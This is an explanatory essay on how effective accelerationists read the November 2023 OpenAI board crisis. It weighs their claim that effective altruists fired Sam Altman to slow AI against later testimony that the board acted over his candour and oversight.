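# How effective accelerationists read the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

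## The five days at OpenAI and the two movements named in the dispute

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was reinstated five days later. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. Its supporters saw the firing as an attempt by effective altruists on the board to slow AI down. When Altman returned, they concluded that the attempt had failed and that AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, had also lost.

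The accelerationist reading is hard to judge without some background. OpenAI's board had powers that most company boards lack, and people used the two movements' names loosely that week, though each has a more specific meaning.

### Who could fire the chief executive

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged funding, very little of which they expected to spend in the first few years. By 2019 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and a pure nonprofit has little to offer investors. So they created a profit-seeking company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn money only up to a cap, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested (OpenAI, 2019).

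The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the company's first duty was to OpenAI's mission: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any task a human can, benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft had put in billions and had no seat. In November 2023 OpenAI was in talks to sell employees' shares at a valuation above $80 billion. Directors of an ordinary company who fired a celebrated chief executive at such a moment would have had shareholders to answer to. OpenAI's directors had a mission statement. (The capped-profit company is gone: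 in October 2025 a public benefit corporation took its place, still under the nonprofit's control, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.)

Under bylaws from January 2016, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members. The board had eight members in March 2019. By November 2023 departures had brought it down to six:

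- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, chairman of the board and president of the company
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, who did not work at OpenAI. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that on a six-seat board, four votes were enough to remove the chief executive. Those votes came from the three independent directors and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats, so the plan needed all four votes, and the independent directors could not have carried it out without Sutskever. On the eight-member board of 2019, four votes would only have made a tie.

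### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with the board and Sutskever told him he was out, according to Brockman's account in CBS News' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman 3 days after OpenAI fired him as CEO*. Brockman got a separate call shortly afterwards and learned that he had lost his own board seat. OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that the board had concluded Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job. The announcement gave no example of this lack of candor, and outsiders supplied their own explanations.

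The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also announced that Brockman would give up the chair but remain an employee. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three researchers followed, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Data Center Dynamics identified the other two as Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years, and Aleksander Madry, who ran a team that evaluated potential risks from AI. Madry's resignation after the board fired Altman suggests that job titles are an imperfect guide to where people stood. Microsoft and the other investors had not expected any of this.

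Over the weekend Altman and the board discussed his return. On Sunday 19 November Altman posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's office with a visitor's badge, captioned "First and last time I ever wear one of these." Many people took this to mean that a deal was close, but that night the directors turned Altman down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who had spoken in favour of a "slowdown" in advanced AI work. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days (Axios, *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO*, 2023). In a post at one in the morning, he promised to hire an independent investigator to report on the whole process that had led to this point.

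That same night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and Microsoft committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that Microsoft had assured all staff of positions, which made the threat easier to believe.

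The letter had around 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other counts put the number at 745, which is also about 97 per cent of the staff.

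Sutskever was one of the signatories. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he had written that morning. His change of side did not settle the matter, because with Altman and Brockman gone, the independent directors still made up three of the board's four members. They held out through Monday while investors explored legal action and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit.

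The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new initial board. Fortune (2023) listed its members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Sutskever also left the board. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley later testified about the firing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

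D'Angelo kept a seat on the board even though he had voted to fire Altman and had held out against the staff letter. The online magazine The Free Press, in a December 2023 article on e/acc, reported that the crisis ended with the dismissal of the board that fired Altman, but only three of the four directors lost their seats. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not at first return to the board.

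OpenAI gave the remaining terms in messages to staff that it later published. Microsoft would get a non-voting board observer, and the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Pachocki, Sidor and Madry had returned. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

### Effective accelerationism

E/acc was about eighteen months old at the time of the crisis. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, announced the movement and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Jezos later conceded that the announcement was partly a joke. That month Jezos and another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, began hosting late-night audio conversations on Twitter about technological progress. Fewer than ten people listened to the early ones, but The Free Press reported that they drew as many as 10,000 by the end of 2023.

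On 10 July 2022 the founders published their case in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), which starts from thermodynamics. They argue that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and disperse it, and that living things are very good at this because they copy themselves. Intelligence speeds up the process, and so does capitalism, which they regard as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to where they do the most. They conclude that physics makes larger and smarter civilisations more probable and that people should help this along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

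Their politics also rest on an argument about variety. They borrow Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. By analogy, an economy full of competing experiments should adapt faster than one steered by a central authority, which has to work from a crude model of a chaotic system. Regulation reduces that variety and so, they think, slows adaptation. The founders were already contrasting their view with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". They also have no special attachment to biological life. Some of them, including Jezos, expect intelligence to move from human bodies into machines and want to speed that up.

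The effective accelerationist argument is weakest where it moves from "probable" to "should". An outcome isn't desirable just because physics makes it likely. One reader illustrated this well in a comment under the post, describing a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients go back into the ecosystem. One of the movement's slogans, "You cannot stop the acceleration", is also odd. Taken literally, it would mean that four people on a nonprofit board were never any danger to the acceleration. In practice accelerationists have worried a good deal about regulators and cautious executives, so the slogan probably works better as a rallying cry than as a forecast.

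The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that both founders have said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord has called this "valuable work", a kind of reliability engineering. They object to fear as the main guide to what gets built, and Bayeslord also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

By 2023 e/acc had wealthy admirers, including Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the best known of them, who added "e/acc" to his X profile. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, a month before the firing, Andreessen (2023) wrote "We believe in accelerationism". He argued that AI can save lives, through new medicines or fewer car crashes for example, so any slowing of AI leads to deaths, and he called deaths that a prevented AI would have averted "a form of murder".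 Someone who accepts this argument will see a board that slows down an AI company as endangering lives.

During the crisis, hardly anyone knew who Beff Jezos was. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian with a doctorate in applied mathematics and quantum information. Verdon had worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and then founded Extropic, a computing start-up.

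### Effective altruists, decels and doomers

The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on, and a dig at, "effective altruism" (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others give priority to preventing a catastrophe from AI, and these are the ones accelerationists have in mind. The Free Press defined effective altruists as people who see technology, and AI in particular, as a threat to humankind's existence, which is far too broad a description of the movement as a whole.

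Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who donates to AI safety work, told The Free Press that there was no point in guessing exactly how an AI would destroy us because, whatever its goal, "if it's much smarter than you, it will beat you". For years only a small circle worried about this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the problem in 2005, and a web forum called LessWrong later became the place to discuss it. Effective altruists took up the cause alongside the rationalists, an overlapping internet community devoted to clear thinking.

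After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, worry about an AI catastrophe spread beyond effective altruists. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". So by that November, fear of an AI catastrophe was poor evidence that someone was an effective altruist.

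Accelerationists called their opponents "decels" or "doomers." "Decel," short for "decelerationist," is a hostile name for anyone who wants AI development slowed, but accelerationists also used it for people who were timid about technology in general, including comfortable employees at large tech companies. A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. That word is usually mocking too, but some doomers have adopted it for themselves.

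"Decel" and "doomer" differ in meaning, and neither is a synonym for "effective altruist". A trade unionist who wants AI slowed to protect jobs is a decel in the accelerationists' sense but may never have thought about extinction. A doomer can work at an AI company, believing that someone careful should be the first to build advanced AI.

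## The accelerationist reading and the reaction to Emmett Shear

About eight hours after the board fired Altman, a young AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis wrote on X, "We really are at war now." Lewis called the firing a "doomer terrorist opening salvo". By then, the board had told the public only that Altman had not been candid with it. Many e/acc supporters saw the firing the way Lewis did, according to Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*.

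On Saturday Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and began sharing posts that spelled out the argument. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, traced one of these threads to Matt Parlmer, who ran a Michigan company called General Fabrication. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that everybody was now ready to throw them out of polite company for quite some time. Verdon, then publicly known only as Beff Jezos, replied that this had been the plan all along: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He wrote that effective altruists and doomers had used up their one shot and that nobody would trust them again. He ended the post by advising his anonymous followers: "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined, anons."

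Verdon's few lines contain several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

- Effective altruists had deliberately worked their way onto OpenAI's board.
- They fired Altman in order to slow AI down.
- This showed that nobody should trust effective altruists to govern a company.
- Founders should therefore pick directors who favour acceleration.

The accelerationists were partly right about who sat on the board. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, reported that at least two directors, McCauley and Toner, had ties to effective altruism. The news site Semafor counted three out of six, in an article that Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes and disputes. But ties to a movement are weak evidence of infiltration, which requires a plan. Two or three directors also could not have fired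 Altman on their own, because that took four votes. Roberts could not tell whether Sutskever was an effective altruist.

The claim about motive had the least evidence in November 2023, though it needed the most. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, hedged, writing that if this really was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just burned $80 billion of value and investors would sue. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the real story might be the directors' worries about AI safety, which it attributed to effective altruism's outsized influence in Silicon Valley. But a person familiar with the board's thinking later told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision.

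The claim about governance is the strongest because it doesn't depend on a plot. A director who sincerely believes AI may kill everyone could justify almost any loss to investors, staff and customers if it made that outcome slightly less likely, and at OpenAI no shareholder had the power to object. A few such directors could wreck the company for reasons that hardly anyone who worked there or used its products would accept. This is a decent argument for not giving such people control of a company, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's directors acted on this reasoning. It also counts against Verdon's own advice, since a director who thinks that slowing AI is a form of murder has just as strong a reason to dismiss a real danger.

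### From "the doomers won" to "the e/accs are in control"

Whole Mars Catalogue, an Elon Musk fan account, wrote, "The doomers won." According to Vice's *'I'm a Doomer'*, the posts that Andreessen shared that weekend also presented the firing as a victory for "safetyists", "doomers" and "decels" over e/acc. But Parlmer and Verdon were declaring the doomers finished before Sunday evening, while nobody knew whether Altman would come back. In December, The Free Press wrote that "the e/accs are in control".

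In the accelerationist reading, the same two camps fought throughout, and within a month the doomers had won and then lost everything. This reading calls for caution because it would have survived either outcome. Accelerationists took Altman's return as proof that the doomers had failed, but they would have taken his permanent removal as proof that doomers had captured OpenAI. They therefore could not learn from the outcome whether doomers had been fighting Altman in the first place.

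A source told The Free Press that almost all of the employees who threatened to quit were of the e/acc mindset. If true, this would make the revolt itself an accelerationist victory. The movement did have some presence at the company, where one employee, Will DePue, had designed the e/acc logo. But the source is anonymous, and the claim covers more than 700 people, including Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. The staff's letter attacked the directors' competence, and employees who were about to sell shares also had financial reasons to want Altman back, whatever they thought of e/acc.

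### Investors who said similar things

Verdon, Andreessen and Lewis were e/acc supporters. Several investors outside the movement said much the same things that week, and some of these investors had money or friends involved.

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. At a conference three weeks after Altman's return, he said that misinformed directors had been "applying the wrong religion" and that the company was now "much better off" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). He thought sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid, and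 considered China a far greater worry.

Reid Hoffman, another early investor in OpenAI, spoke at the same conference. He called the firing "a failure of board governance" and was glad to have Altman back, but in the remarks that Robison reports he did not blame anyone's religion. An investor could therefore side with Altman without adopting the accelerationist reading.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and an ally of Musk, wanted a different remedy from Verdon's. In the post that Lichtenberg quotes, Sacks called for Altman's return, a board of founders and investors with "skin in the game", and the conversion of the nonprofit into a C-corp, the ordinary form of American company. Musk would get shares for having put in the first $40 million or more. Sacks summed this up as "undo all the shenanigans". Unlike Verdon, who objected to the directors' beliefs, Sacks objected to a structure in which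 directors answered to no owners. His objection would apply equally to a board with no effective altruists.

Hostility to effective altruism also spread to the heads of AI companies. On the day OpenAI announced Altman's return, the chief executive of Cohere, another AI developer, sent staff a letter criticising the movement's "self righteousness" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

All of this helped Altman, who needed employees, investors and the public to see the board as the problem. People who accepted the accelerationist reading asked about the directors' beliefs and had little reason to wonder what Altman had kept from the board.

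Altman worked hard for his return. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account of the days after the firing from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker. Altman flew back to his house in San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told the reporters that he had stopped work at six each evening for a round of Negronis and urged people to relax, but also that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. The investigation, published in April 2026, was about Altman's honesty. People close to him had privately questioned whether he could be trusted, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

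This explanation may be correct even though it is convenient, and accelerationists probably reached it without Altman's help. Lewis had posted it by the first evening, and e/acc's founders had been naming effective altruists as their opponents since 2022.

### Was Altman an accelerationist?

The two-camp reading assumes that Altman was an accelerationist fired by decels. The Free Press called him the movement's "poster boy", but noted that he does not call himself e/acc. The case for seeing him as an accelerationist rests partly on his conduct, since he turned OpenAI's research into products and pushed hard for growth, and partly on a few remarks. In 2022 he tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me". The same year he called techno-optimism the only good solution to current problems, which City AM's *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI's Sam Altman* treats as a coded jibe at decels.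 In a December 2023 interview he said, "You gotta deploy."

Altman had also been warning about AI for longer than most people, which would be unusual for an accelerationist. In a 2015 blog post that thezvi reproduces from The New Yorker's article, he wrote that a superhuman machine could wipe us out without being evil, because it might pursue some other goal and not care about us. In 2023 he told Congress that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and he toured the world warning politicians about existential danger.

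The casting could still hold if Altman never meant the warnings. Marantz gives this some support in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. When OpenAI was starting, Marantz says, Altman's pitch was that the technology was so frightening that governments ought to regulate him. It worked especially well on the researchers he wanted to hire, because many of the best were frightened themselves. Thezvi concludes that Altman played up the risks when that was useful and plays them down now that it isn't.

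But if Altman's warnings were aimed at an audience, his accelerationist remarks may have been too. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman tends to tell different groups possibly conflicting things, so that each feels he shares its concerns. If so, a four-word tweet is weak evidence of his convictions. His conduct is better evidence, and it shows that he is in a hurry. But that doesn't settle whether he is an accelerationist, because people who fear AI and want a careful company to build it first are also in a hurry.

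### The appointment of a self-described doomer

When the board named Emmett Shear interim chief executive on Sunday night, his appointment seemed to confirm the accelerationist reading. Shear had posted about AI for much of 2023, and Vice collected the posts. In September he had said he favoured slowing down. He explained that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, a pause would take it to 0, and he would aim for "a 1-2 instead". That is a cut of 80 to 90 per cent, and proposing it makes him a decel by any definition.

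In April Shear had also described e/acc as "the movement that rejects reality" and accused its members of doing whatever was most convenient and enriching for themselves. On a podcast that summer, according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 50 per cent and compared it to "a universe-destroying bomb". He had once written that he would rather have actual Nazis rule the world forever than flip a coin on the end of all value. Yudkowsky had given him a small part in a Harry Potter fan fiction that is popular with effective altruists. Shear had also been consulting for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, as he mentioned in Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023).

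The posts also contain much that an accelerationist could have written. In August Shear called himself a doomer and, in the same sentence, "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. He described such an AI as a "pit trap with spikes" on the way to progress, which people should steer around while moving forward. In July he had called himself a techno-optimist who also thinks human-level AI might be catastrophic. So Shear was a decel about human-level AI, but not in the wider sense of someone timid about technology in general.

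The board may not have picked Shear for these views, though Gizmodo wrote that it "undoubtedly" did. The same article says that other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down, including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, and Alex Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Neither would be an obvious choice for a board that wanted to slow AI development. That report is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. Still, the simplest explanation is that the directors needed somebody credible within a couple of days and Shear was willing. They evidently didn't mind his views on slowing down, which gives the accelerationist reading some support, though much less than "undoubtedly" implies.

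In the statement announcing that he had taken the job, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting. He said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wasn't crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models". Besides the promised investigation, his plan for the first thirty days was to talk to employees, partners, investors and customers, and to rebuild the management team so that it could "drive results for our customers". The plan did not mention slowing research down.

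There is some reason to doubt Shear's denial. He had a company to calm and good reason to play down a quarrel over safety, and he was relying on what the directors had told him in a matter of hours. He also used the word "specific", so the directors might have had a general worry about safety. Bloomberg reported, according to Gizmodo, that Shear later threatened to quit unless the board told him why it had fired Altman, which seems inconsistent with his having checked. Perhaps the directors had told him what the reason wasn't and he was still waiting for evidence of what it was. Even so, Shear feared AI so much himself that he would have had little cause to be ashamed of a safety motive, and he denied it flatly.

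The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Employees Replied ‘Fuck You’ When Asked to Meet New CEO* reported that employees declined an invitation to hear Shear at an all-hands meeting and responded with a "fuck you" emoji. They wanted Altman back, and Shear had taken his job, so their response should not be read as a vote on the speed of AI research.

By Monday evening Shear was in talks about giving up the CEO job. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, told staff in a memo that management was in touch with Altman, Shear and the board but could not give a final answer that night, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAi In ‘Intense Discussions’ To Unify Company* (2023). Segan, in *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars*, credits Shear with negotiating Altman's return within 72 hours. Taylor (2023), in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*, reported that when the deal came, Shear posted that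 he was "deeply pleased" and glad to have been "part of the solution". Shear called it the route that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", and Altman replied, "lol love you Emmett."

Shear described Altman's return as the safest outcome available, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he represented the decels at OpenAI. An accelerationist could fairly answer that he had no choice but to accept it, since nearly the whole staff was about to leave for Microsoft, but that doesn't explain why he also endorsed it on safety grounds.

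In December Shear told Mercury that he was "not that into slowing down right now", because AI was not yet close enough to human level for a pause to teach anyone much. He also told Segan that the labels had stopped meaning anything. In his view people disagree about two separate things, namely how big a deal AI is and how fast to go, which gives four positions:

| | Go fast | Slow down or regulate |
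|---|---|---|
| **AI is a massive deal** | The original e/acc | Effective altruists worried about AI |
| **AI is not that big a deal** | Techno-optimists such as Andreessen | Left-wing critics of big technology companies |

On this account, the original e/acc and the worried effective altruists agree about nearly everything except whether it would be bad for machines to replace humans. The investors who put "e/acc" in their profiles mostly just liked technology and disliked regulation, and so many of them joined that the movement became ordinary techno-optimism. "Like I'm an e/acc now," Shear said. "Technology's awesome."

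The grid is Shear's own and puts him in a slightly favorable light, but unlike the two-camp picture, it places Altman in the top row with the directors who fired him, because of his public warnings. Shear, who had dealt with both sides that week, told Mercury that he saw no significant difference between Altman's beliefs and the board's about how soon advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. He admitted that he couldn't know what anyone was really thinking. If he was right, the directors fired Altman for some reason other than a disagreement on those questions.

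## Why the board fired Altman

Accelerationists say the directors fired Altman to slow AI down, but the directors say they fired him because they could not trust what he told them. After leaving the board, Toner wrote on X that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work," she added (Robison, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, 2023).

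The board's stated reason for firing Altman, that he was "not consistently candid", could have been reason enough at OpenAI, though it can sound like a phrase that a board uses to hide its real reason. The independent directors were the main check on the company, and most of what they knew came from Altman and his staff. If they couldn't rely on the chief executive's reports, they had no way of knowing when to use their power. Even a director who wanted AI built as fast as possible might decide that the board had to fire such a chief executive.

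### What Altman's colleagues said about him

In 2025 lawyers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI questioned the former directors under oath. One lawyer put six incidents to McCauley and asked whether each had contributed to the firing. She said yes every time, according to the extracts published by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
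- He told the directors that OpenAI's safety board, which reviewed new releases, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and they came to believe this was untrue.
- He did not tell them that OpenAI had released a GPT-4 test in India without a safety review.
- He did not tell them in advance about the release of ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
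- He falsely claimed that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need a safety review.

The lawyer worded the list, so it doesn't show how much weight McCauley gave each incident. But five of the six are about something Altman said or failed to say.

Toner described other complaints that had nothing to do with the speed or safety of AI. D'Angelo heard about OpenAI's startup fund from other guests at a dinner. When he asked about it, the directors learned that Altman owned it. Altman had not told them, although he sat on the board as someone with supposedly no financial interest in OpenAI. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because Quora had a product that used several companies' AI models. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival models would be too great a conflict. Toner concluded that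 Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Altman also proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board, but dropped the idea when three directors objected.

Sutskever made the longest case against Altman. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. D'Angelo most likely requested the memo, and he asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots Sutskever used came from Murati. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". When a lawyer asked what action he had considered appropriate,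 Sutskever answered, "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several departures in 2023 gave him that majority. Accelerationists could fairly call this a plot, but Sutskever does not look much like an effective altruist infiltrator. He testified that he had not spoken to Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, and at one point he had supported removing Toner from the board. He also held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, according to Heath, so a collapse of the company would have cost him a fortune.

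Jurors heard much of this in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner said there had been "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. She had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that senior leaders had also raised concerns.

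Murati, who had worked with Altman every day, complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She said he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. Sutskever repeated his accusations in person. He said Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

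Musk, who lost the case, wanted Altman to look dishonest, and his lawyers chose their evidence accordingly, which is a reason for caution about the overall picture. But that doesn't explain why Sutskever would say these things under oath. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by then, so he had little to gain from damaging its chief executive.

According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He has also said that he was too averse to conflict. That could explain some of the incidents, since someone who hates conflict may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear without any larger scheme. But a board that depends on accurate reports has much the same problem whether its chief executive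 misleads it on purpose or out of a wish to please.

### The evidence for an effective altruist motive

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, and McCauley also had ties to the movement. People around Altman were already worried about its influence. The investor Peter Thiel warned him about it at a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*. Thiel's warning is not evidence of what the directors wanted.

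Toner's own writing is better evidence. In October 2023 she and her co-authors published a paper for policymakers on "costly signals", which are promises or actions that leave the sender worse off if they turn out to be empty. A public commitment to test AI models is one example, because a company that breaks it damages its reputation. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, lists the paper's three case studies as military AI, governments' promises about democratic AI, and companies' release of language models.

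The dispute was over the third case study, in which Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back its model Claude until another company had released something similar. They wrote that Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. Toner was an OpenAI director praising a competitor for moving more slowly than OpenAI, and accelerationists can reasonably take this as a sign of her preferences. Altman told her that she had harmed the company. Sutskever testified that he had found the article strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate". Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better.

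But the paper also led to one of the alleged lies. Altman wanted Toner off the board because of it, and McCauley said he falsely claimed to have McCauley's agreement. Even directors who had no objection to removing Toner could object to such a misrepresentation. The paper therefore fits both accounts, and Altman's response to it may have mattered more than its contents.

According to The Wall Street Journal, two days before the firing OpenAI executives discussed their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". A jury had just convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most famous supporter, of fraud. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", and Sutskever was in the Slack channel where they were talking. Perhaps the directors with ties to the movement expected to lose their seats and acted first. That would make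 the firing a fight over control of the board rather than an attempt to slow research. The timing is a problem for this theory, because Sutskever and the independent directors had already been discussing Altman for weeks.

Some contemporary reporting supported a safety motive more directly. The Japan Times (2023) reported, citing two anonymous sources, that several researchers had written to the board to warn about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The sources also said that the board had worried about OpenAI commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. That worry is easy to believe, given the directors' anger about ChatGPT. The letter is harder to reconcile with the six incidents that McCauley confirmed, none of which involved anything like it.

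#### The talks with Anthropic

The day after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, joined a call with the board and expressed excitement, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

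Toner denied this after the deposition became public, though she and Sutskever agree that a call took place. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors were supportive. The article also reports that Sutskever named Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but his testimony did not go that far. Sutskever, unlike Toner, spoke under oath, but he was recalling calls from two years earlier and hedged several answers.

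The merger talks with Anthropic are probably the best evidence for the accelerationist reading. A merger would have put OpenAI under people whom Toner had just praised for their restraint, and it would have removed a competitor, which might have let both companies move more slowly. But Anthropic was building advanced AI too, so handing it OpenAI would have been an odd way to stop anyone from doing so. The talks also began after the firing, when the board was in a crisis and needed a new leader. If the directors had fired Altman to bring about a merger, they would probably have checked for practical obstacles beforehand.

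In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first link, and his lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant. The questions did establish that Toner moved in the same circles as Anthropic's founders. Eddy seemed to be hinting at divided loyalties, but a director could favour Anthropic over OpenAI without wanting AI to slow down.

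#### "Consistent with the mission"

Accelerationists have often cited a remark that Toner made during the crisis. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent. Robison's article, drawing on an interview with The Wall Street Journal, reports that an OpenAI lawyer told Toner that week that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign and the company fell apart. She insisted that even OpenAI's destruction might fit the mission.

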